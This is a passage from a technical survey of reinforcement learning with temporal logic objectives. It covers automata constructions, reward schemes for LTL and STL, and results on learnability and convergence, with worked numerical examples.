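These numbers are only partly reassuring, because researchers choose tasks their tools can handle. Brindise and colleagues observe that practical examples are typically simple, such as reaching one place while avoiding another, and that generating the automaton is computationally demanding. Hasanbeig and colleagues reduce some of the computation by building the product on the fly, so the software constructs only the combinations of states that the agent visits.

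Brindise and colleagues avoid the automaton. Their algorithm marks every subformula as true, false or open at each time step, and they propose using these marks as the state of a reward machine. The marks are easier to interpret than an automaton's state numbers, but their number grows with the length of the episode. The researchers have not yet trained an agent this way.

### Tasks that never end

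LTLf cannot describe an endless patrol. On a finite sequence, the pendulum formulas G F up and F G up both reduce to "up at the last step", because at that step "eventually" and "always" both refer only to the present. Over infinite sequences, the formula for visiting A and B forever is:

G F A ∧ G F B

A Büchi automaton for it needs three states.

| State | at A | at B | elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
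| q₀: A comes next | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |
| q₁: B comes next | q₁ | q₂ | q₁ |
| q₂: round just completed | q₁ | q₀ | q₀ |

The automaton accepts a sequence if it visits q₂ infinitely often. A robot that alternates between A and B forever satisfies this condition, even if its rounds take 10 steps, then 100, then 1,000. If it completes a million rounds and then stays at B, it fails the condition. We therefore cannot tell from a finite recording whether the formula is true, so the reward cannot depend on knowing this.

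Designers can likewise add a prohibition by giving the automaton an extra state with no way out. In *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) use an agent that has to alternate between a yellow and a red zone while avoiding a blue one. Their automaton moves to such a state when the agent enters the blue zone.

### Formulas that need a jump

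The automaton for the patrol is deterministic, meaning that from any state, each label leads to exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for F G up, which means that the pendulum must eventually stay up.

To see why, suppose there were one. If its input is "up" at every step, the formula is true, so the automaton must reach an accepting state after some number of steps. If the next input is "down" and every later input is "up", the formula is still true because the pendulum fell only once, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Repeatedly inserting a "down" after each such visit produces a sequence on which the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton therefore accepts the sequence, but the formula is false because the pendulum falls infinitely often. The argument needs determinism to ensure that changing later inputs doesn't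 change the states the automaton has already visited.

Allowing more than one possible transition for the same label solves the problem. In Voloshin and colleagues' version, the automaton can stay in state 0 on any label or jump at any time to state 1, which is accepting. It remains in state 1 only while the pendulum is up. If the pendulum falls, the automaton moves permanently to a dead state. A sequence satisfies F G up exactly when the automaton can jump at some point and then stay in state 1 forever.

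General Büchi automata can require an agent to choose between transitions repeatedly during a run, and Hahn and colleagues point out that the agent cannot always choose well without knowing what comes next. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton restricts these choices. It has an initial part and a deterministic accepting part, and a run that enters the accepting part cannot leave it. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the only choices are jumps from the initial part to the accepting part.

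The product MDP includes the jump as an extra action, usually written ε, which changes the automaton's state but not the environment's. A pendulum agent therefore learns both how to balance and when to jump, which signals that it will not fall again. If it jumps too early, it earns no more reward in that episode, but it can wait longer before jumping in the next one.

Some limit-deterministic automata do not work in random environments. For example, an automaton might force the agent to jump before a coin toss, either to a state that accepts only heads or to one that accepts only tails. Together, the two states accept every outcome, so the formula is always true, but the agent guesses correctly only half the time. Hahn and colleagues use a construction that prevents this problem, so the highest probability of acceptance in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula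 in the environment.

The jump can also reduce the number of states. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the size of a limit-deterministic automaton is at most exponential in the length of the formula if no "until" occurs inside an "always". For other formulas, the automaton can be about as large as the deterministic alternative.

### An early scheme that failed

That alternative is the Rabin automaton, which needs no jump because it has a richer acceptance condition. The condition uses one or more pairs, each consisting of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. The automaton accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. For F G up, one state and one pair are enough, with "up" as the good transition and "down" as the bad one.

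In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed rewards based on this condition. For each pair, they defined a reward function that gives R₊ for a good transition, −R₋ for a bad one and 0 for any other. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then at least one of these reward functions leads to such a policy, provided the penalty is large enough relative to the reward and γ is close enough to 1.

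Hahn and colleagues disproved the claim with a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are goals, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is, and "go" takes it to one of the two neighbouring corners at random. The formula requires the robot to settle in one of the goals and never enter the forbidden corner. The robot can satisfy it by choosing "go" once and then "rest" forever.

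The Rabin automaton has one pair for each goal, so each reward function gives reward for only one of them. Suppose it rewards the first goal and the robot lands in the second. Staying there earns no reward, so the optimal policy is to move again, which leads back to the start half the time and to the forbidden corner otherwise. If the robot is equally likely to reach either goal from the start, the probability x of settling in the first goal satisfies x = ½ + ½ · ½ · x, so x = ⅔. The other reward function has the same flaw, so under either one the optimal policy breaks the rule a third of the time, even though another policy never breaks it.

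### Rewarding recurrence without rewarding frequency

A Büchi automaton has no pairs to choose between, so the obvious reward is 1 for every visit to an accepting state. This fails too because, as in the patrol with the loose wire, more frequent visits can outweigh the danger of failing. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, action A leads with certainty to a loop that passes through an accepting state every second step. Action B leads to a loop that is accepting on every step, but only with probability α; otherwise, the agent gets stuck. The discounted returns are:

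A: 1 / (1 − γ²)  B: α / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, A is worth about 50 and B is worth 60, so the agent chooses B and satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 instead of 1. This happens whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ). (Voloshin and colleagues give the threshold as ½, which is its limit as γ approaches 1.)

Hahn and colleagues' remedy is to end the run at random. After each accepting transition, the run stops with probability 1 − ζ and the agent receives a reward of 1. There is no other reward and no discounting. After k accepting transitions, the probability that the run has stopped is:

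1 − ζᵏ

If accepting transitions continue forever, this probability approaches 1, however rare they are. If they stop after 20, it is about 0.18 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.002 for ζ = 0.9999. A higher ζ therefore makes the reward less sensitive to accepting transitions that eventually stop. Hahn and colleagues demonstrated this with a choice between two chains of states. One has many accepting transitions but never reaches an accepting loop, and the other has no accepting transitions until it reaches such a loop. At low values of ζ, Q-learning estimated the same value for both chains. As ζ approached 1, its estimate for the second chain became the higher of the two, and at ζ = 0.9999 its estimate for the first had fallen to the true value of 0.

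Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors instead. In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which has to be much closer to 1. More exactly, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) must go to 0 as γ approaches 1. An agent that starts in an accepting state and returns to one every n steps then has the return:

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B · γⁿ⁻¹)

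Their experiments use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. The return is 0.999 for n = 2, almost the same as for n = 1. For n = 1,000 it falls to about 0.50, so these values are better suited to tasks with short rounds.

Voloshin and colleagues' eventual discounting removes the dependence on n. The agent earns 1 in each accepting state, and γ applies only to those states, so time spent elsewhere costs nothing. After k accepting visits, the return is:

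1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

This, multiplied by 1 − γ, is the stopping probability in Hahn and colleagues' scheme with ζ = γ. In practice, the agent now receives a reward at every accepting visit instead of a single reward at a random moment. According to Alur and colleagues, Hahn and colleagues had already modified their own scheme in this way. Voloshin and colleagues also bound the loss in satisfaction probability by 2 · log(1/γ) times the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that fail.

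The scheme with two discount factors belongs to the same family. Alur and colleagues show how to replace several discount factors with the largest of them plus a chance of ending the run. With Bozkurt and colleagues' values, the discount factor becomes 0.99999 everywhere, and the run has about a 1 per cent chance of ending at each accepting state.

| Scheme | Reward | Discount factor | Value of A | Value of B |
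|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in accepting states | 0.99 everywhere | 50.3 | 60 |
| Random stopping, ζ = 0.99 | 1 when the run stops | none | 1 | 0.6 |
| Two discount factors | 0.01 in accepting states | 0.99 in accepting states, 0.99999 elsewhere | 0.999 | 0.6 |
| Eventual discounting | 1 in accepting states | 0.99 in accepting states, none elsewhere | 100 | 60 |

Bozkurt and colleagues apply a small discount outside accepting states so that overestimated values can fall in loops with no accepting state. Suppose every entry in the Q-table starts at 1 and the agent is in such a loop, where the true value is 0. Without discounting, each update replaces a 1 with 0 + 1, so the estimate never falls. With γ below 1, it shrinks a little at each update. Random stopping and eventual discounting lack this protection.

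All of these schemes work only if their parameters are close enough to 1, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* says it is unclear how to choose these values in practice.

### The accepting frontier

Rewards can also be rare when a task has many parts. Hasanbeig and colleagues address this with a generalised Büchi automaton, which has several accepting sets and requires infinitely many visits to each. For the patrol, one set stands for A and the other for B.

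*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) bases the reward on an accepting frontier, the collection of accepting sets that the agent still has to visit in the current round. The frontier starts with all the sets. Each time the agent reaches a set in the frontier, it earns a fixed reward and that set is removed. When the agent reaches the last set, the frontier resets and a new round begins. A robot that moves back and forth between A and B therefore keeps earning rewards, and it receives the first one halfway through the round. If it stayed at A, it would earn only one.

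The frontier is a form of memory that the agent needs to observe. A generalised automaton for the patrol can have a single state, and the product then contains no information about where the robot has just been. In the hallway between A and B, a deterministic policy would always turn the same way and visit only one of them. In *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) solve this by adding a record of previous visits to the automaton's state, which makes the product larger. With k accepting sets, there are up to 2ᵏ such records for each original state.

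The frontier also does not fix the frequency problem. If there is only one accepting set, it is always in the frontier, so with an ordinary discount factor the agent receives the plain reward again, under which B scores higher than A.

### Training on the product

Once the rewards are in place, any standard algorithm can run on the product. Bozkurt and colleagues used Q-learning, with the jumps as extra actions in the table. In their first experiment, a robot on a grid had to reach and stay in one of several safe squares without entering an unsafe one. It slipped sideways a fifth of the time. The shortest route carried a 20 per cent risk of entering an unsafe square, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a longer route without that risk. Because the values approximate satisfaction probabilities, the table also showed roughly how likely the robot was to succeed from each square.

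Hasanbeig and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states by replacing the table with neural networks. Their proof that maximising the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability covers only finite environments. For continuous environments, they rely on experiments, in which the algorithm found policies that satisfied the temporal logic formula where such policies existed.

### Changing the meaning of the formula

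The schemes above are meant to make discounting agree with LTL. In 2017, Littman and colleagues instead changed the logic to agree with discounting. In their geometric LTL, each temporal operator has a parameter μ and expires at a random time. After each step, it remains active with probability μ. "Eventually" means that something happens before the operator expires, and "always" means that something holds until it expires.

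With μ = 0.9, the delivery robot satisfies the geometric version of F delivery with probability 0.77 on the short, risky route and 0.35 on the long, safe one. These are the same numbers as the earlier discounted returns, but they are now the correct values because the designer has asked for a prompt delivery. The guard robot's objective also becomes smoother. With μ = 0.99, a robot that leaves its post with probability 0.001 per step satisfies the geometric "always at the post" with probability 0.91, instead of 0 under ordinary LTL.

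The drawback is that the designer must choose μ for every operator, and the choice affects which policy is best. A designer who doesn't care how long the delivery takes cannot express that with any μ below 1.

The restraining bolts that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 keep the meaning of the formula but add it to another goal. An agent already has its own sensors and reward, and a separate authority attaches LTLf formulas with their own rewards. The formulas can refer to facts that the agent cannot sense. For example, a cleaning robot might sense only its position and the dirt, while the bolt's formula prohibits cleaning a room until the people there have left. The agent receives the state of the bolt's automaton and the extra reward, and learns to satisfy both goals as well as it can. Despite its name, the bolt does not physically stop the agent. If the robot's own reward for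 cleaning a room is 10 and the bolt adds 5 for waiting, the robot will clean without waiting when it cannot get both.

Restraining bolts also accept the logic LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf. With regular expressions, a specification can require a light to be on at every second step, with no condition on the steps in between, which is impossible in LTLf.

All of these finite-sequence languages compile to the same kind of automaton, so the designer's choice among them matters less than it might seem. Camacho and colleagues based a common format on this in 2019. A designer can write one requirement in LTLf and another as a regular expression, and attach a value to each. Software turns each requirement into an automaton and combines the automata into one reward machine. Learning algorithms that exploit the structure of a reward machine therefore work unchanged with requirements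 written in any of these languages.

### By how much a formula holds

LTL formulas use true-or-false propositions, which suit an office grid better than a car on a motorway. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds formulas from comparisons of real-valued signals, such as "speed > 25", and attaches time intervals to the operators. For example, G[0,10] means "at every moment from now until 10 time units from now".

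Each formula has a robustness score ρ, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. The size of the score says by how much. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, give the standard rules, which for the main operators come to:

- ρ(f > b) = f − b
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = min(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))
- ρ(φ or ψ) = max(ρ(φ), ρ(ψ))
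- ρ(G[a,b] φ) = the minimum of ρ(φ) over the interval
- ρ(F[a,b] φ) = the maximum of ρ(φ) over the interval

If a car must stay more than 2 metres behind the next one for ten seconds and the smallest gap is 2.5 metres, the score is 0.5. If the gap shrinks to 1.9 metres for an instant, the score is −0.1, no matter how well the car drove the rest of the time. Taking the minimum also means comparing quantities in different units, so the score of "gap > 2 metres and speed < 30 metres per second" depends on whether the designer measures speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

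An agent can maximise either the expected score or the probability that the score is positive, and these objectives can favour different policies. A policy that always scores 0.1 satisfies its formula every time, while one that scores 5 half the time and −1 otherwise averages 2 but fails half the time.

During an episode, the rest of the signal is unknown, so software computes an interval that contains the final score. Suppose the formula is "x > 5 at some point in the next ten steps" and the highest value of x so far is 3. The final score will be at least −2, but it has no upper limit yet.

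Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use these intervals as propositions for a reward machine. For example, a transition can fire when the lower end of a formula's interval rises above a threshold. The machine tracks the stages of the task, and STL describes the events that separate them. Several machines can run in parallel, and the agent receives a weighted sum of their rewards. One could sometimes compile the whole task into a single automaton, but Gómez Ruiz and colleagues argue that the resulting large automata are hard to interpret.

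Their first test was a grid in which the agent must pick up a key and open a door. They trained five agents with the machine and five without it on each of seven grid sizes. On the largest, 12 × 12, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it. The spread around 0.20 shows that one of the five agents without the machine solved the task and the other four earned nothing. On the 7 × 7 grid, both groups did equally well. The test provides little evidence about STL, because its formulas use only "has the key" and "opens the door", which an ordinary reward machine could read as propositions.

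A driving simulation made more use of the logic. One formula detects when the car has been too close to another car for ten steps in a row, and a second detects when it has stayed out of the right-hand lane for ten steps. When Gómez Ruiz and colleagues changed the penalty for staying out of that lane, the trained agents' use of it changed in the expected direction.

The clearest benefit came in a version of the cart-pole task, in which the cart has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there, all while balancing the pole. The machine pays 1 per step at first, 2 after the cart has reached A, and 10 in B. Some agents settled near A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore added a second machine that ends the episode when this formula becomes true:

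F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0)

The second machine detects a cart that stays left of centre for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. With this machine, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the runs without it remained at about 800. But the formula depends on hundreds of past steps, and neither the cart's position nor the machine's state shows how long the cart has been on the left. Unless the agent also observes that time, two situations that look identical to it can differ in how soon the episode will end, so the process it learns from is no longer Markov.

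## What is lost when a formula becomes a reward

The reward schemes for endless tasks work only if a discount factor, or the probability of continuing after an accepting transition, is close enough to 1. The same difficulty arises even in the simplest task, reaching a goal once.

Suppose a robot has to satisfy F goal and can either jump across a gap or wait at a door. The jump takes it to the goal at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into a pit it cannot leave. The door leads to the goal and opens with probability 0.05 on each step. It eventually opens with probability 1, so waiting is the better policy for satisfying the formula.

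With a reward of 1 on arrival, jumping has an expected return of 0.9 whatever the discount factor γ. The return for waiting is:

0.05 + 0.05 · 0.95γ + 0.05 · (0.95γ)² + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95γ)

| γ | Return for jumping | Return for waiting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.34 | jump |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 | jump |
| 0.995 | 0.90 | 0.91 | wait |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.98 | wait |

The crossover is at about 0.994. More generally, if the door opens with probability q per step and the jump fails with probability f, waiting has the higher return only when:

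1 − γ < q · f / ((1 − q)(1 − f))

If the door opens with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05, γ has to be above 0.9994. If the original door stays but the jump fails only 1 per cent of the time, γ again has to be above 0.9994. The designer chooses γ before q and f are known, because the agent is supposed to find out such probabilities. A value like 0.999999 works in more environments, but it still fails if the door is unlikely enough to open. It also tends to slow learning, since rewards up to about a million steps away affect every estimate.

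### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that for F goal, no reward machine with discounting preserves optimality for all transition probabilities, so designing a better one does not remove the problem. Their counterexample has the same structure as the jump and the door.

Suppose some reward machine did always lead to the right choice. In an environment where the jump always succeeds and the door never opens, the machine must give jumping a higher return than waiting forever, by some margin m. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all the remaining rewards together are worth less than m/2.

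Now suppose the door can open, but so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for the first t steps. Waiting then earns at most slightly more than m/2 above the return for endless waiting. If the jump can also fail, but with a probability so small that this lowers its return by less than the remaining margin, jumping still has the higher return, even though waiting now reaches the goal with certainty and jumping does not.

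Discounting can make an agent choose a plan that is far less likely to succeed. If arrival earns a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a door opens with probability 0.0001 per step, waiting has an expected discounted reward of only about 0.01, even though the door will almost surely open eventually. The agent would instead choose a jump that succeeds 2 per cent of the time.

The proof does not depend on the machine's finite memory, so the result also covers bounded rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues note that a small change to the proof gives the same result for safety formulas such as G post. However, the designer must fix the reward before the probabilities are chosen, since a high enough γ gives the right answer in any one environment.

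### Average reward and its limits

Long-run average reward does not have this flaw when the task is to reach a goal. A two-state machine is enough, giving a reward of 0 per step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 per step afterwards. The average is 1 if the robot ever arrives and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability, which is 0.9 for jumping and 1 for waiting. For safety, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

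"Infinitely often" is harder to turn into a reward. The formula G F charger, for example, requires a robot to keep returning to its charger. A machine could give a reward of 1 on each of the 100 steps after a visit. A robot that recharges every 100 steps then averages 1 per step, while one that recharges every 10,000 steps averages 0.01, although both satisfy the formula. A gamble that strands the robot half the time and otherwise leaves it at the charger averages 0.5, so the agent would choose it over recharging every 10,000 steps. Extending the reward period only lengthens the recharging interval at which this problem starts, and if the machine gives rewards forever after one visit, the robot needs to visit only once.

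Alur and colleagues prove that every machine that reads only propositions fails in this way. The machine has finitely many states, so a long stretch without charging eventually sends it round a loop. The average reward on that loop must be lower than the average for constant charging, or the reward would not distinguish never charging from constant charging. A robot that sends the machine round the loop many times between visits to the charger still satisfies the formula, but its average reward is close to the loop's.

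They left open whether a machine built for the environment's particular states and actions could do better. The average-reward translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows that it can. The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. Software then searches the product MDP for sets of states where the robot can circulate forever and satisfy the formula, and fixes one action for each state in such a set. For the charging robot, these actions form a route that keeps passing the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the robot follows the route and no further reward once it leaves.

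A robot that keeps to the route averages 1 whether it passes the charger every 5 steps or every 5,000. The fixed actions are necessary because a machine that rewarded any movement within the area would also reward a robot that stayed in a corner away from the charger. A policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, but it can be lower, as it is for a robot that keeps charging forever along some other route. For every policy, there is also another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. So the best policies for the reward are also best for the formula, and a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the best satisfaction probability.

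If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record the transitions observed so far and recompute the routes whenever a new one occurs. With two environment states, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 16 candidate transitions and 65,536 sets of them. The machine can then need up to 262,144 states, compared with three when the designer knows which transitions are possible.

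The paper's example of why the reward needs memory is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car drives the same road as one that never stopped, so without memory both get the same long-run average reward.

### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Even if a reward preserves the best policies, the agent still has to find one of them. The usual standard is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a number of samples known in advance, the learned policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the size of the environment, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward.

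Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such an algorithm if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether the formula is true. "Coffee within ten steps" meets this condition, but F coffee, G post and G F charger do not.

The proof uses two environments that are hard to tell apart. In each, a robot stands in front of a red button and a blue button. In the first environment, pressing the red button opens the way to the goal with probability p, and pressing the blue button drops the robot into a pit with probability p. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The second environment swaps the colours. The robot can satisfy F goal with probability 1 by pressing only the red button in the first environment and only the blue button in the second.

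If N presses have done nothing, the robot has learned nothing about which environment it is in, and no policy is close to optimal in both. Whatever rule it uses to choose a policy, in at least one of the environments it will be wrong at least half the time. The chance of N presses without effect is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of failure there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, the robot needs:

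N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this comes to about 1,600 samples for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for every environment. The result holds even for an agent that can sample any state and action, as in a simulator.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to the other formulas by showing that any formula without a fixed deadline has a sequence that can repeat any number of times while the outcome remains reversible. For G post, the sequence is "at the post" at every step, and leaving the post later would violate the formula. They attach the labels from these sequences to a more general version of the two environments and obtain the same bound on N.

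Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility result for safety objectives and traced it to a lack of robustness. Suppose a guard robot can choose between a post it can hold forever and one where it has a one-in-a-million chance of being pushed off at each step. A tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make it choose the second post. As shown earlier, this risk lowers the probability of satisfying G post from 1 to 0 but barely changes a discounted return.

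This tolerance of small errors makes discounted reward learnable, but it also prevents discounted reward from matching the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that the mismatch remains even if the conversion may add states and actions to the environment, as the schemes in the previous section do. Their result covers conversions that do not depend on the transition probabilities and in which each step of the new environment uses a bounded number of steps in the old one. No such conversion can turn G post into a discounted reward whose nearly optimal policies are always nearly optimal for the formula.

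The title of *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) states a general condition for learnability. An objective is continuous if two trajectories that agree for long enough always have nearly the same value. Discounted reward is continuous, but F coffee is not, because two trajectories can agree for a million steps without coffee and still have the values 1 and 0.

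Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues. In a version of the button task, they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in five settings and gave the algorithms between 10 and 100,000 samples. They repeated the training to estimate the probability that the learned policy was within 0.1 of optimal. For each p, this probability rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples increased, but the algorithms needed many more samples when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues describe this growth in the number of samples needed as exponential. However, p fell by a factor of about three from each setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p, as in the bound, would also look exponential across the settings.

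### Learning in the limit

A weaker guarantee is that the agent eventually finds an optimal policy, with no bound on how long this takes. Q-learning with a fixed γ does not guarantee this for LTL formulas, because it can converge to the jump. In 2021, no known algorithm guaranteed it for all LTL formulas without extra knowledge of the environment.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* translates the formula into average reward, then solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k and calls a PAC algorithm with an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so on average fewer than two rounds fail. The paper proves that from some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is exactly optimal.

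For the jump and the door, γ passes the crossover in round 172. (The average-reward machine gives a reward on every step after arrival, which multiplies both returns by the same factor.) The robot cannot recognise that round, because calculating the round number requires knowing q and f.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that this approach gives little insight into how convergence proceeds. For reachability, they start instead from PAC algorithms that need some quantity such as the smallest transition probability. Their agent estimates that quantity and runs the algorithm with new values as the estimate improves. They prove that the agent becomes exactly optimal in the limit, and experiments on standard benchmarks support their account of how it converges.

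Some of the two-discount schemes set γ to 1 from the start outside accepting states, which looks simpler, but overestimated values in a loop with no accepting state then never fall, as the previous section explained. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. In its example, one action leads to an accepting loop worth 1 and the other to a dead end worth 0, but any number solves the Bellman equation for the dead end. If the estimate for the dead end is 2, the agent chooses it.

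They prove that the solution for a given policy is unique if γ is below 1. If γ = 1, it is unique provided that the value is 0 in every state from which the policy can no longer leave a group of non-accepting states. A programmer can meet this condition in a Q-table by starting every value at 0, but a neural network's initial outputs are rarely exactly 0, and training it on one state also changes the values of others.

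An undiscounted agent can fail even when its Q-values are correct. Suppose it can stand still or take a step that leads to success with probability 0.8. Standing still once doesn't reduce its chance of success, since it can take the step later, so both actions have a Q-value of 0.8. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of standing still never succeeds.

### Guarantees that assume something about the environment

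The impossibility proof relies on p being unknown, so it may not apply to an agent that starts with some knowledge of the probabilities. Fu and Topcu's 2014 PAC algorithm must be told which transitions are possible. In the same year, Brázdil and colleagues presented a PAC algorithm for reaching a goal, using a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, and described how to extend it to LTL. Voloshin and colleagues later combined such a bound with a simulator that can start from any state.

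*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under any fixed policy, the robot eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that group. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, it has visited every state in such a group twice. By then, its behaviour normally shows what it will do for ever. In the button task, T grows as p shrinks, so the number of states alone does not measure the difficulty.

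Their algorithm needs T but not the map of possible transitions. It assumes that any action tried fewer than k times in a state is certain to succeed, computes the best policy under that assumption and follows it for T steps. This leads the agent towards actions it has not tested enough. After k tries, the algorithm uses the observed frequencies instead. It stops when the current policy can reach only well-tested states within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal, and the number of samples needed grows polynomially with T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions.

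Polynomial growth can still be steep. In one experiment, a robot had to keep visiting two squares of a small grid and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the theorem sets k at about 71 million for each of the 48 state-action pairs and guarantees a policy within 0.3 of optimal. The program took about 40 minutes, and every run that Perez and colleagues observed ended with an optimal policy. They suspect that k is far larger than necessary.

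A designer who knows only the smallest non-zero transition probability, p_min, can calculate an upper limit on T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

|S| is the number of states. The formula assumes that the robot may have to get through all of them by a sequence of the least likely transitions. On the small grid, where p_min is 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, compared with the true value of 19. Knowing p_min is therefore enough for a guarantee in principle but can be of little use for planning an experiment.

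*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) also assumes p_min but bounds the regret, here the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes. It proves that the regret grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero. A user can stop training once the bound on that average is small enough. Unlike a PAC guarantee for a final policy, this result covers the average performance of the policies used during training.

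For tasks of the form "reach the goal and avoid the pit until then", the algorithm uses the data so far to calculate a range for every transition probability in each episode, and plans for the most favourable environment within those ranges. It follows the plan until the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes, because an episode in which the robot gets stuck could otherwise last for ever. For other formulas, the algorithm first learns which transitions are possible, then identifies the parts of the product where the robot can satisfy the formula for ever, and treats reaching them as the goal.

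In a grid-world test, this method converged in fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues. However, its proven regret bound is loose. Any algorithm's regret over K episodes is at most K, because the shortfall in one episode is at most 1. For a product with 12 states and four actions, δ = 0.1 and deadlines of at most 100 steps, the bound drops below K only after about a billion episodes.

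### The open problems of 2021

Alur and colleagues ended with four open problems. Later work has resolved two of them, on average-reward translation and convergence in the limit, and combining known results answers a third.

| Problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| Can one translate every LTL formula into a reward machine with average reward and preserve optimality? | Yes, if the machine may depend on the environment's states and actions. It can be exponentially large. |
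| Can one convert every LTL task into an ordinary reward task, possibly in a modified environment, without knowing the probabilities? | Yes for average reward: build that machine and take the product. |
| Is there a conversion to discounted reward that keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal, if one new step may take unboundedly many old ones? | The average-reward results do not settle this. |
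| Is there an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy for every LTL formula? | Yes, but the agent cannot tell when it has arrived. |

The paper on average-reward translation lists only the first and last of these as results. The second answer follows because the product construction preserves optimality for both average and discounted reward. It gives no information about discounted reward.

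PAC guarantees were not among the open problems, and the negative result still holds. The algorithms of Perez and colleagues and of Majumdar and colleagues do not contradict it, because they assume a known value for a quantity that the theorem leaves unknown.

### How much this matters in practice

The impossibility theorem covers the worst case, and many real environments are easier. The button task depends on a pit that the robot cannot leave. In a communicating environment, where the robot can get from any state to any other, a robot that moves at random eventually reaches every goal with probability 1. Safety formulas remain hard in communicating environments, because a single bad step violates them permanently.

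A designer may also know p_min. The rules determine it in a board game with dice, and whoever builds a simulator chooses the slip rate. Nobody can give a comparable lower limit for the faults of a physical machine. For rare accidents, the theorem restates an ordinary statistical fact. After a million steps without an accident, we cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, an accident rate of three in a million. That rate means a risk of at most 3 per cent over a shift of 10,000 steps, but it makes an accident certain over an endless run.

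For most applications, the best response is therefore to set a deadline. If the jumping robot has to reach the goal within D steps, waiting succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95ᴰ, which is above 0.9 when D is at least 45. With a shorter deadline, jumping is the better policy. The designer no longer has to guess a discount factor. A PAC guarantee is also available, because the first D steps always determine whether the formula holds.

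The deadline requires the agent to observe the time left, which can multiply the size of the product by D, and the number of samples needed grows with D. Deadlines are also clumsy to express in plain LTL. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" takes a formula with 100 parts, and they recommend more compact languages for such requirements.

A deadline can still approximate the objective of reaching the goal eventually. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses this approximation for two-player games, assuming that good strategies reach the target quickly on average. For the robot at the door, the average wait is 20 steps, so by Markov's inequality at most 20/D of the runs take D steps or longer. A deadline of 400 steps therefore lowers the success rate by at most five percentage points. Choosing a deadline this way requires knowing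 or estimating the average wait, which is another property of the environment.

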